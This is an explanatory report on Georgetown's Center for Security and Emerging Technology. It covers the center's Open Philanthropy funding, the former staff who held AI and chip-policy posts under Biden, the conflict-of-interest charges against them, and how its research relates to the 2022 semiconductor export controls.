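# Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Biden-era AI policy, 2023 to 2024

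## What is CSET, and why did Open Philanthropy pay to create it?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington, D.C. Its researchers study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect national and international security. Georgetown launched the center in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2021 former CSET staff were working in the White House, and in 2023 and 2024 several held posts there and in the Commerce Department that dealt with AI and computer chips. Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, was on OpenAI's board when it removed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Critics have since charged that CSET's main donor gained influence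 over federal policy through these people. CSET says it contributed to several major policies.

The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. In Georgetown University's launch announcement, *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*, he said the center was needed because demand for policy analysis of AI had "grown much faster than the supply". Much of his founding team also came from the security agencies. Dewey Murdick, the first director of data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, and William Hannas had followed Chinese science and technology for the CIA. Toner came from Open Philanthropy.

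Murdick took over from Matheny in 2021 and led the center until September 2, 2025, when Toner succeeded him (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). Under Murdick, the center became large for a single-subject think tank. It had two people at its founding, more than 50 full-time staff by August 2021, and 63 in 2023.

### What a think tank does, and for whom

A Washington think tank cannot make policy. Its staff write reports, brief officials and congressional aides in private, testify when a committee invites them, and answer agencies' public requests for information. CSET has sent formal responses to the Commerce Department on risks in the semiconductor supply chain and to Homeland Security on student visas. In its annual report for 2023, CSET (2023) counted more than 50 reports, over 300 briefings and eight testimonies. By then it had also translated 510 foreign documents,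 most of them Chinese, and published 192 of the translations. These counts don't show whether the work changed any official's decisions.

Think tanks also supply government staff. Thousands of political appointees leave when the presidency changes hands, and the new administration fills many of their posts from universities and think tanks. Analysts who take these jobs bring their contacts, ways of thinking and perhaps a half-finished proposal, without their old employer having to lobby for any of it. This makes a think tank's influence through former staff harder to trace than its influence through reports.

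The offices that matter most in CSET's case are two small ones near the president and one bureau in the Commerce Department. The National Security Council (NSC) is formally a committee of the president, the vice president and senior cabinet members, but the name usually means its White House staff. They convene the departments, draft options and presidential orders, and check that the departments carry them out. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and coordinates research programs across agencies. It does not regulate companies, so it has to work through the president's decisions and plans that other agencies adopt.

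The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers binding export controls on "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to sell one abroad first looks for it on the bureau's control list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If any of these triggers a license requirement, the company applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it.

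The rule often makes the licensing decision nearly certain in advance. Where BIS has announced a "presumption of denial", few applicants can expect a license, and the requirement works much like a ban. BIS also asserts authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so a rule written in Washington can bind a factory in Taiwan. A rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how its drafters define the item, for instance on how fast a chip must be before it needs a license. Few officials can judge such thresholds without help, which gives technically trained outsiders a chance to influence the rules.

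### Open Philanthropy's case for the grant

Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to decide how to do the most good. Many of them prioritize catastrophic risks from AI, and the foundation funded CSET through its program on those risks.

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons on a web page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which CSET staff reviewed before publication. It expected governments to act on AI more often as research advanced, through major funding decisions or regulation. Whether such action did good or harm would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. A donor who accepts this has little reason to back a particular law, but a strong reason to fund good advisers who will be there when the details become clear.

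Open Philanthropy also endorsed an argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report that former Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote for another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Danzig argued that people who make security policy concentrate too much on technological superiority, which is not the same as security. A country that is ahead can still suffer from accidents or from what he called emergent effects, properties of a whole system that nobody can find in any one of its parts. He cited the First World War as an emergent consequence of the way states had adapted to new technology.

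For AI, the worry covers both systems that fail in ways their builders did not intend and situations that no single government chose. For example, rival states may drift into an arms race as each responds reasonably to the other, or one may fear in a crisis that it must use its weapons first or lose them. Open Philanthropy thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such dangers "much worse", and that officials who shared the concern would help reduce them.

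This reasoning is somewhat at odds with CSET's later reputation, which owes much to its research on limiting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Denying technology to a rival seems to be a way to stay ahead. One could reconcile the two by arguing that a secure lead gives a country room to be careful, but Open Philanthropy did not make that argument when it explained the grant.

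Much of the case concerned Matheny himself. The foundation's staff had spoken with leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, whom they did not name, and concluded that these leaders respected him. They judged him "unusually attentive" to the risks of new technologies and believed he broadly shared their interest in cost-effective ways of "doing as much good as possible". That phrase is nearly a definition of effective altruism, though they did not use the term. As evidence they mentioned his years in global health and his part in founding the nonprofit New Harvest.

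Open Philanthropy reported that CSET's goals included assessing technology worldwide, especially in countries of interest to US policymakers, writing reports and briefings that offered "practical policy options", and preparing its people, including students and outside affiliates, for "key roles within the policy community". That last goal is ordinary for a school of foreign service, which exists partly to train diplomats and officials. The later moves from CSET into government were therefore an intended result of the grant, and the intention was public. The goal was not tied to any particular office or policy.

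### The reservations, and Matheny's departure

Open Philanthropy called the grant "an excellent bet" under its hits-based giving approach, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. It also warned that too little might be known about advanced AI for anyone to give useful advice yet. Heavy government involvement, "especially regulation", might come too early and do harm, and CSET could cause this merely by drawing attention to AI. The foundation believed that CSET shared its caution, which it found somewhat reassuring. This concern about early regulation fits poorly with the claim that Open Philanthropy funded CSET to get AI regulated, but it dates from 2019, nearly four years before the release of ChatGPT, and the foundation's views could have changed by then.

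Another reservation was about leadership. Open Philanthropy wrote that if Matheny left, "we would need to reconsider our support for, and alignment with," CSET's future plans. He left about two years later. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. In August 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million for CSET over three years.

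The foundation had promised only to reconsider, and it may have done so and liked what it found. Its short public description of the August grant does not mention Matheny or include an assessment of CSET's record. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one was "validation" of the center's work and of the policy outcomes starting to follow from it.

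When CSET announced the money, it listed among its achievements that former staff now worked for the NSC, OSTP and Congress. Placing people in government had been a goal from the beginning, so on that view Matheny's move was a success for the grant as well as a loss to the center. The dates fit this reading, but they fit equally well if the funder simply trusted Murdick, whom it had praised in 2019 as part of the founding team.

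### The money

Open Philanthropy's own grant pages give these sums:

| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million | five years | launch of CSET |
| January 2021 | $8 million | not stated | general support |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million | three years | general support |
| undated, after the August 2021 grant | $3.33 million | three years | study of dual-use research in the biosciences |

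Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET total $105.25 million. Press accounts often give less. The Washington Examiner put the total at $97 million between 2019 and 2021. That figure is the sum of the original $55 million and the $42 million increase that CSET announced in August 2021, and it leaves out $8 million granted in January of that year. The $42 million appears to combine two grants, $38.92 million for general support and $3.33 million for the biosciences project. Murdick also left out the $8 million when he referred to a "second" grant, which The Hoya counted as a third round of funding.

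CSET's 2023 report lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in the tier of $100 million and above. The next tier, $1 million to $6 million, held the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. According to CSET's announcement, Hewlett's main contribution was $5 million over five years for work on AI and cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy's share of the money was about 82 percent if every other donor on the list gave the most its tier allows, and about 96 percent if they all gave the least.

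Outside endorsements of CSET are not always independent of Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended the center to its members. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* says that its staff relied on research by current and former Open Philanthropy employees, and discloses that Open Philanthropy had made unrelated grants to the charity.

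In response to concerns about its dependence on its donor, CSET says that the donor does not choose its research. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, the agenda comes from policymakers' questions and from gaps that staff identify. The center accepts money only from parties who "respect our commitment to intellectual independence", and it keeps an internal register of its employees' outside interests. It also says it does not advocate for policies, although its publications may include researchers' views on which actions would promote security.

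The form of the grants gives this some support. Most of the money was for general purposes, so CSET's researchers did not have to persuade the foundation to fund each project. Murdick called this freedom the center's main advantage over other think tanks. A donor that gives general support can still exert influence by choosing whom to fund and whether to renew. Tessa Baker, then director of operations, told The Hoya that the larger grant depended on the foundation's trust that CSET would pursue the mission in the grant agreement.

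By the end of 2023 Murdick was promising to diversify the center's funding, and later donor lists reflect that effort. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists Microsoft, Google Research and a fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, as new donors. It puts Open Philanthropy in a top tier of "$10,000,000+". The drop from $100 million reflects a change in the label, since the list still seems to count all gifts since the center's founding.

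The donor list in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers only gifts made in 2025. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and Craig Falls, an individual donor, each gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and Apple gave between $15,000 and $100,000. Danzig, whose argument had helped to justify the first grant, and NVIDIA, whose AI chips are the best-known target of US export controls, each gave less than $15,000.

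The 2025 list does not include Open Philanthropy under either that name or Coefficient Giving, the name it took in November 2025. This is consistent with CSET's 2021 announcement of funding through 2025 and does not necessarily mean a falling-out. In September 2026, the donor list in CSET's funding policy still had Open Philanthropy in the top tier, but that list is also cumulative. Neither list shows whether Coefficient Giving still supports the center.

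## Who moved from CSET into government, and was there a conflict of interest?

Four former CSET staff members held technology posts under President Biden. Their titles come from official biographies and, for Matheny, from a press report of his appointment.

| Name | Role at CSET | Government posts from 2021 | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | founding director | coordinator for technology and national security, NSC; deputy director for national security, OSTP; deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security | March 2021 to June 2022 |
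| Tarun Chhabra | senior fellow | deputy assistant to the president; coordinator for technology and national security, NSC | 2021 to 2025 |
| Saif Khan | research fellow | director for technology and national security, NSC; senior advisor, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party; counselor for critical and emerging technologies to the Secretary of Commerce | not stated |
| Ben Buchanan | director of the CyberAI project | director for technology and national security, NSC; White House special advisor for AI | all four years of the administration |

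Matheny held his three titles at once, as FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported when he was appointed. They gave him a place in both of the small White House offices that deal with technology. After leaving, he became chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organization, so he was outside government throughout 2023 and 2024, including when Biden signed the executive order on AI in October 2023.

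Chhabra had the widest authority and held it the longest. According to his Aspen Security Forum biography, he led policy on export controls, investment into and out of the United States, and data security, as well as diplomacy with allies on these subjects. He eventually held nearly the same NSC title that Matheny had, and probably inherited it, though his biographies do not date the change.

Khan was also the Commerce Secretary's "principal advisor and coordinator on AI policy", according to *Saif Khan*, his page at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The page gives no dates. The House created the select committee in January 2023, so his work there falls in the second half of Biden's term. The source for Buchanan's four years is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*.

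### What CSET added to each career

Matheny hardly needed CSET to be a candidate. He had run IARPA and been Assistant Director of National Intelligence, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. He had also helped lead the national AI research plan of 2016 and joined a White House committee on AI in 2018. When he was appointed, he was a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose recommendations Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had just praised in public. Running CSET must still have helped, because he spent two years leading a staff that studied the subjects he would handle in the White House.

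Chhabra's case is similar. He had already been a director of strategic planning at the NSC and a speechwriter to the secretary of defense, and he had run a project on international order at the Brookings Institution.

Khan is the strongest example of CSET turning someone into a government official. He has two degrees in physics and one in law, and he had worked as an intellectual property lawyer for technology companies, including Hewlett-Packard. CSET is the first policy job listed in his published biographies. He worked there on semiconductors and AI, which he later worked on at the NSC. His training suited him to questions about chip thresholds, but without CSET he would have had no record of policy research on them.

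Buchanan was a Georgetown professor who had written books on AI and cybersecurity, so he too had a reputation apart from CSET. His connection to Matheny came through the center, where Matheny was director while Buchanan ran the CyberAI project. Matheny later brought him into the White House.

### How Georgetown lent Buchanan to the White House

Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law that lets universities, state governments and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies. The Washington Examiner obtained records of the arrangement through a freedom of information request and reported on them in April 2026. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, explains the general rules for these assignments.

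An agency initiates an assignment when its managers decide they need a particular person. That person must consent and must have held a career position with the lending organization for at least 90 days. Universities qualify automatically as lenders, but a nonprofit may first need certification from an agency, which then applies across the government.

The agency and the home institution then sign a written agreement covering the person's duties, supervision, pay and leave. It should also guarantee the person the old job, or a comparable one, at the end. The person can either take a temporary federal appointment or go "on detail", which means remaining an employee of the home institution for most purposes. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, so he was presumably on detail.

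The borrowing agency may reimburse the lending institution for all, some or none of the cost, and OPM advises that whichever benefits more should pay more. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan at the end of each month, so taxpayers paid for his White House work even though the university issued his paychecks. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET could have paid for that work only if the reimbursement fell short of the full cost, and the Washington Examiner reported no shortfall.

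An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. Four years would be barely long enough to cover Buchanan's time in the White House. The newspaper did not report when the agreement ended, so he may have moved to an ordinary appointment at some point, perhaps when he became special advisor.

During the loan, the main federal conflict-of-interest laws apply. One of them bars assignees from matters in which they, their close family, a partner or an organization they are connected to have a financial stake. For Buchanan, that organization was Georgetown. Under OPM's wording, it is not clear that the ban covers a donor who supports the organization, and even less clear that it covers a company in which the donor has invested. The critics mostly object to that gap.

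Agencies use such loans because they have too few experts. In a law review article, Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) call the practice "governing by assignment" and describe it as a response to a hiring crisis that is worst in science and technology. OPM says agencies use the program too little.

Records of the program are incomplete, though. Agencies have not had to send their agreements to OPM since 1997, and in 2022 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that OPM lacked complete and accurate data on the program. When the journalist Todd Feathers asked OSTP for its list of organizations approved to lend staff, in a request published as *IPA mobility program agreements*, OSTP replied that OPM had stopped keeping a master list years before.

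As a result, nobody can readily count how many people from CSET or any other think tank entered government this way. Khan's case, for example, is unclear. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, listed him as a visiting professor while he was an NSC director. A loan from Maryland would explain both positions, but his biographies do not mention one.

### Fellows on a nonprofit's payroll

The Horizon Institute for Public Service also places technology specialists in government, but it pays them itself. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, was on the team that launched CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said the idea came from hiring for CSET in 2019. Many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and he knew of few programs that could train them.

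Open Philanthropy agreed to pilot a fellowship, which Zwetsloot ran before he had his own nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's grant page shows that the foundation put $2,869,940 into the 2022 class, which had 15 fellows. Horizon then became a separate organization. Good Ventures, another body through which Moskovitz and Tuna give money, donated $11.8 million to Horizon in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

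Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, then approach government offices and think tanks. If a fellow and a host choose each other, the fellow works there full time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year. The arrangement has not changed much. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) tells students that Horizon provides the salary and benefits while the host organization supervises and directs the work.

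The government paid Buchanan for his public work, whereas Horizon's donors pay for the public work of its fellows. Open Philanthropy was the donor for the first class. If donors' money creates a conflict of interest, it does so much more directly for the fellows than for Buchanan.

Some Horizon fellows have worked on subjects close to CSET's main ones. One completed his fellowship at BIS, where he studied whether export controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Another supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Both received offers to stay in government. CSET has also hosted Horizon fellows. The placements were bipartisan. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

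### The charge and the replies

In October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. He described CSET and RAND as part of the same network.

His sources had two complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, objected to the network's ideas because they thought its concern with catastrophe would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. That is a dispute over priorities, and an official can be wrong about priorities without having a conflict of interest.

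The other complaint was about the funders' ties to AI companies. In 2021, Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic, then a new AI company. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its program officer for AI policy, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Raji argued that if the government required licenses for advanced AI, only a few companies could comply, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest, and called the arrangement "a conflict of interest". David Skaggs, a former board chair of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

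Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that it was "misguided" to think the foundation, its funders or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests". He said that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, that it gave the foundation no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the big companies but not their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised that any return on the Anthropic investment would go to philanthropy.

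No licensing law existed, so neither side could prove who would gain from one. But Anthropic was an awkward example for the critics. One of its co-founders, Jack Clark, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners".

Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or send fellows to offices of its choosing. Levine said Open Philanthropy had not actively taken part in screening, training or placing fellows, even in the program's first year.

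The early documents support these answers only in part. The 2021 call for applicants, which Open Philanthropy issued in its own name, offered to help people "interested in our priority areas" try out policy work. It allowed a placement to be renewed only if the foundation, the fellow and the host all agreed. A later version, from August 2022, said the program would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. So Open Philanthropy did want people who cared about its subjects. There is no evidence that it told them what to conclude, and the Washington Examiner found fellows who had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

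Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the charge in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on July 1, 2024. He sent similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation. He noted that agencies had met the early deadlines in Biden's AI order while hiring only 150 people for AI roles. He suspected that IPA staff had done the rest of the work, and cited critics' concern that they were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

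Citing a New York Post report, Cruz wrote that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows in AI roles at the NSC and the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and concluded that large AI companies were steering policy from the inside. A wealthy investor's philanthropy is weak evidence for that. Cruz also asked Raimondo for the name, title, duties and written agreement of everyone on loan to her department, which was a sensible request given how little OPM knows. His letter does not mention CSET, Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan or even Khan, who had come from CSET to advise Raimondo.

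On September 13 Cruz wrote to Matheny at RAND, mainly about RAND's part in the AI order. This letter, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee, lists Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that can choose some of the company's directors. He was one of the first trustees, whom Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described in September 2023 as "financially disinterested". But he resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a company notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. It was fair to ask RAND about Matheny's brief trusteeship, but it began 15 months after he left the White House.

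Much of this argument took place before anyone outside government had seen Buchanan's records. The Washington Examiner published an account of the records in 2026 and connected them to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company at about the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Buchanan then helped restrict chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions.

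Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and reported only to Biden and his senior aides. He pointed out that President Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts.

The records show who hired Buchanan, who employed him and who paid. The newspaper reported no instruction from Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz and no contact with Anthropic over chip policy. It conceded that Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean that donors dictated his views, and donors often pick people who already agree with them.

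The dates also weaken the theory that money was the motive. Open Philanthropy made its founding grant to CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic's letter came after Buchanan had left office. But Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic, which could gain from limits on its Chinese competitors' compute, while his foundation was supporting CSET, where some of the officials had worked. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

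On this evidence, Buchanan's appointment does not look like a conflict of interest in the legal sense. The records cover only his employment and do not include the other three's ethics disclosures or recusals, so they cannot rule out conflicts for those three.

### After government

Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic and is a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra*. So an official who led the development of export controls went to work for a company that wants to keep them. This looks worse than anything in Buchanan's record. Whether it was improper depends mainly on whether he and the company discussed a job while he was still making policy, and his biographies do not give the date Anthropic hired him. It is equally possible that the company wanted him because it already agreed with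 his work.

Khan went to the Institute for Progress, where his page lists studies from late 2025 on whether the United States should sell advanced NVIDIA chips to China. Buchanan became an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University rather than returning to Georgetown.

People have also moved from government to CSET. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden as under secretary of commerce for industry and security after 36 years at the Department of Defense, has since joined CSET's advisory board. He also advises the law firm Covington and other companies on export controls, which CSET studies and businesses must follow. Joel Meyer, another board member, is a former Homeland Security official who runs Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies.

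## Which Biden-era policies can be traced to CSET's research?

In 2023 CSET had five main lines of research: the testing and regulation of AI, its use by the US government and military, technological competition (including export controls), the AI workforce, and China's methods of acquiring technology. It had separate projects on cybersecurity and biological risk. By 2024 it also had a separate team for AI governance. One of the center's most widely read publications that year was about Huawei's AI chips and the limits of US export controls.

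CSET reported over 600 "engagements with decision-makers" for 2023. That total seems to include some 300 media interviews as well as briefings and testimonies. For 2024, CSET reported hundreds of briefings and more than 80 pieces of analysis. CSET staff testified to Congress or its advisory commissions at least three times that year.

A policy can be traced to CSET's research only if the advice came before the policy and matches what the government did. The case is stronger if someone who wrote the advice was in office at the time and if people who took part confirm the connection. It is weaker if others, especially people with more power, were urging the same thing.

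### What CSET recommended on chips

CSET gave its first advice on chips in the month it opened. On January 10, 2019, Matheny (2019) responded to the Commerce Department's request for comments on controlling emerging technologies. He advised against controls on most AI software, which is easy to copy and hard to define. He also thought AI chips were "not currently desirable points of export control" and recommended controlling the equipment that makes them.

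He objected that chip controls would lead China to make its own chips. The US government had stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight. China substituted a local design, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and Chinese chip designers gained the money and experience. Equipment seemed safer to control because a few companies, nearly all in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, made machines so large, fragile and complex that a rival could hardly steal or copy them.

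In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, as the main choke point. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced type, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon made the next best. Khan estimated that without these and other foreign tools, Chinese factories would eventually fall back to a 90-nanometer process at best. Leading AI chips needed 16 nanometers or less; smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors on a chip. The United States already required licenses for many of the machines but often granted them, so Khan suggested a presumption of denial.

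*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) argued that controls on chipmaking equipment had to come first, because controls on chips could work only once China had lost the ability to replace the chips itself. Two months later, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) estimated that denying China the equipment would reduce its share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent with capacity weighted by the number of transistors it could produce. The paper recommended that democracies keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use, but not sell them to its military or surveillance agencies.

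*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) gave the fullest version of the plan in January 2021, just before Biden took office. The table compares it with the rule BIS issued on October 7, 2022.

| Subject | Khan's advice, January 2021 | Rule of October 7, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced Chinese-owned factories | presumption of denial | presumption of denial |
| Technology level for logic chips | 28 or 16 nanometers and below would work longest | 16 or 14 nanometers and below |
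| Existing foreign-owned factories in China | exempt them if they obey the chip rules | case-by-case review |
| Advanced AI chips for civilian buyers | permit broadly | presumption of denial |
| Chips made abroad with US tools | control only for major risks, when allies won't cooperate | control |
| Allies | act together | United States acted first |

The two are similar on equipment, even in details such as the treatment of foreign-owned factories. Khan had also written that the Netherlands and Japan would be more willing to join if the United States put "skin in the game" by restricting its own toolmakers. Estevez, then head of BIS, used the same phrase in October 2022 to explain why the government had not waited for them. Both countries agreed in January 2023 to follow. Estevez's reasoning matches Khan's, but the phrase is too common to prove that he had read Khan.

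The government imposed the kind of broad chip controls that Khan had warned against. He thought they could "severely and irreparably harm" the US semiconductor industry, because Chinese customers spent far more on foreign chips than Beijing spent on subsidies. The harm has been smaller than he feared, at least for NVIDIA. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, partly because it designed weaker chips to comply with the rules, although China's share of its sales fell from 21 to 13 percent.

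Later rules went further. NVIDIA had replaced its banned A100 and H100 chips with the A800 and H800, which BIS thought nearly as good for training AI. In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to a much larger set of chips and equipment, barring exports of the two replacements to China (Allen, 2025). In December 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and claimed authority over more chipmaking equipment built abroad, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands.

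### How the 2022 controls came about

The best account of the decision is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), for which reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and Matheny had instructions to start on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, and Sullivan backed them. Controls on AI chips were an extension of that plan. Biden approved the package by early 2022 but asked his staff to keep it narrow.

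Officials then waited for allies, until two events led them to move faster. NVIDIA was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit. One former official said the controls were not a response to the exercises, but that the exercises made the need for speed clearer.

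Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy, mainly because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra knew what he wanted from his first day and that the team "stretched the rubber band" of existing law as far as it would go. In this account, Matheny was one of several people who turned the ideas into a plan, but no particular decision is attributed to him. He left the White House four months before the rule came out.

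The advice on equipment preceded the policy and closely matched it, its main author was in the government, and participants confirm the connection. The controls on chips went further than the papers had proposed. Khan and his colleagues may have changed their minds once in office, or their superiors may have wanted more. The Wire China does not establish which. Its statement that CSET's scholars had called for tighter control of both chips and equipment makes the papers sound closer to the final rule than they were.

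The aims had changed as well. Khan and Flynn wanted China to remain dependent on imported chips so that democracies could limit how it used them, which requires continued sales. In a September 2022 speech that Steinfeld (2025) quotes, Sullivan said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also called export controls a possible "new strategic asset" that could wear down an adversary's military over time. A government that wants the largest possible lead has much less reason to allow sales of good chips to China.

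Chhabra defended the change in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said letting a rival have technology two generations old became popular only after the Soviet Union fell, when the United States had no major enemy. He also said expectations about language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, though officials found it easier to explain the chips' use in designing weapons. None of CSET's chip papers from 2019 to 2021 made language models central to its case.

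### Who else wanted the controls

The first Trump administration had already tried most of the methods. In 2018, before CSET existed, it cut off American exports to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that was equipping a new $6 billion factory. American and Dutch equipment companies withdrew their staff, and the factory stopped work. Khan and Flynn later cited this as evidence that equipment controls could succeed. The administration also pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and in 2019 the Dutch government let the export license lapse.

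When the Commerce Department restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, suppliers found that they could keep shipping goods from outside the United States. In 2020 the department expanded its foreign direct product rule, which covers items made abroad with American technology. This stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The Biden administration later used the Huawei rule as the legal model for restricting advanced chips to China as a whole. Khan had discussed the rule in 2021, but as an existing tool that had proved effective against Huawei.

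The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, recommended export controls in its 2021 report. According to Abdelhady, a lawyer who reviewed the commission's proposals, its main aim was to protect the American and allied advantage in chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, who led its research on export controls, also joined the administration. Matheny was a member of the commission, so it was not wholly separate from CSET. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wire China that the commission and CSET were the two most influential outside institutions on the controls.

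CSET makes a fairly modest claim about its role in the controls, and the documents support its account. It says its work "helped inform thinking across multiple administrations" on equipment, but it does not take credit for the restrictions on chips. It says that when those restrictions arrived, its researchers "pivoted" to whether China could rent the same chips through cloud services.

Two other claims in the same passage are weaker. CSET says it was the first to point out that AI research and national security depend on advanced chips. But the Commerce Department notice that Matheny responded to in January 2019 already listed AI chipsets among the technologies the department might control. CSET also says its early work on supply chains laid part of the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories, and links to Khan's 2021 paper. Khan did recommend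 such subsidies, but he also mentioned that members of Congress had already introduced the CHIPS for America Act in 2020.

### Did longtermists write the chip controls?

In 2023 the socialist magazine Jacobin attributed the chip controls to longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future and therefore to preventing human extinction. Many effective altruists hold this view. CSET does have social ties to longtermists. Khan co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center of longtermist research. Its acknowledgments thank Flynn, Matheny, Toner and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser.

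One page of Khan's 2021 paper also fits the theory. In a box headed "An AI Governance Proposal", Khan suggested that the United States and its allies require reports on who buys AI chips and how many. They could then cut off buyers whose unsafe AI development might start "a race to the bottom". Longtermists often worry about such a race. But the government did not adopt this plan in 2022. It denied chips to China regardless of how carefully a Chinese buyer developed AI.

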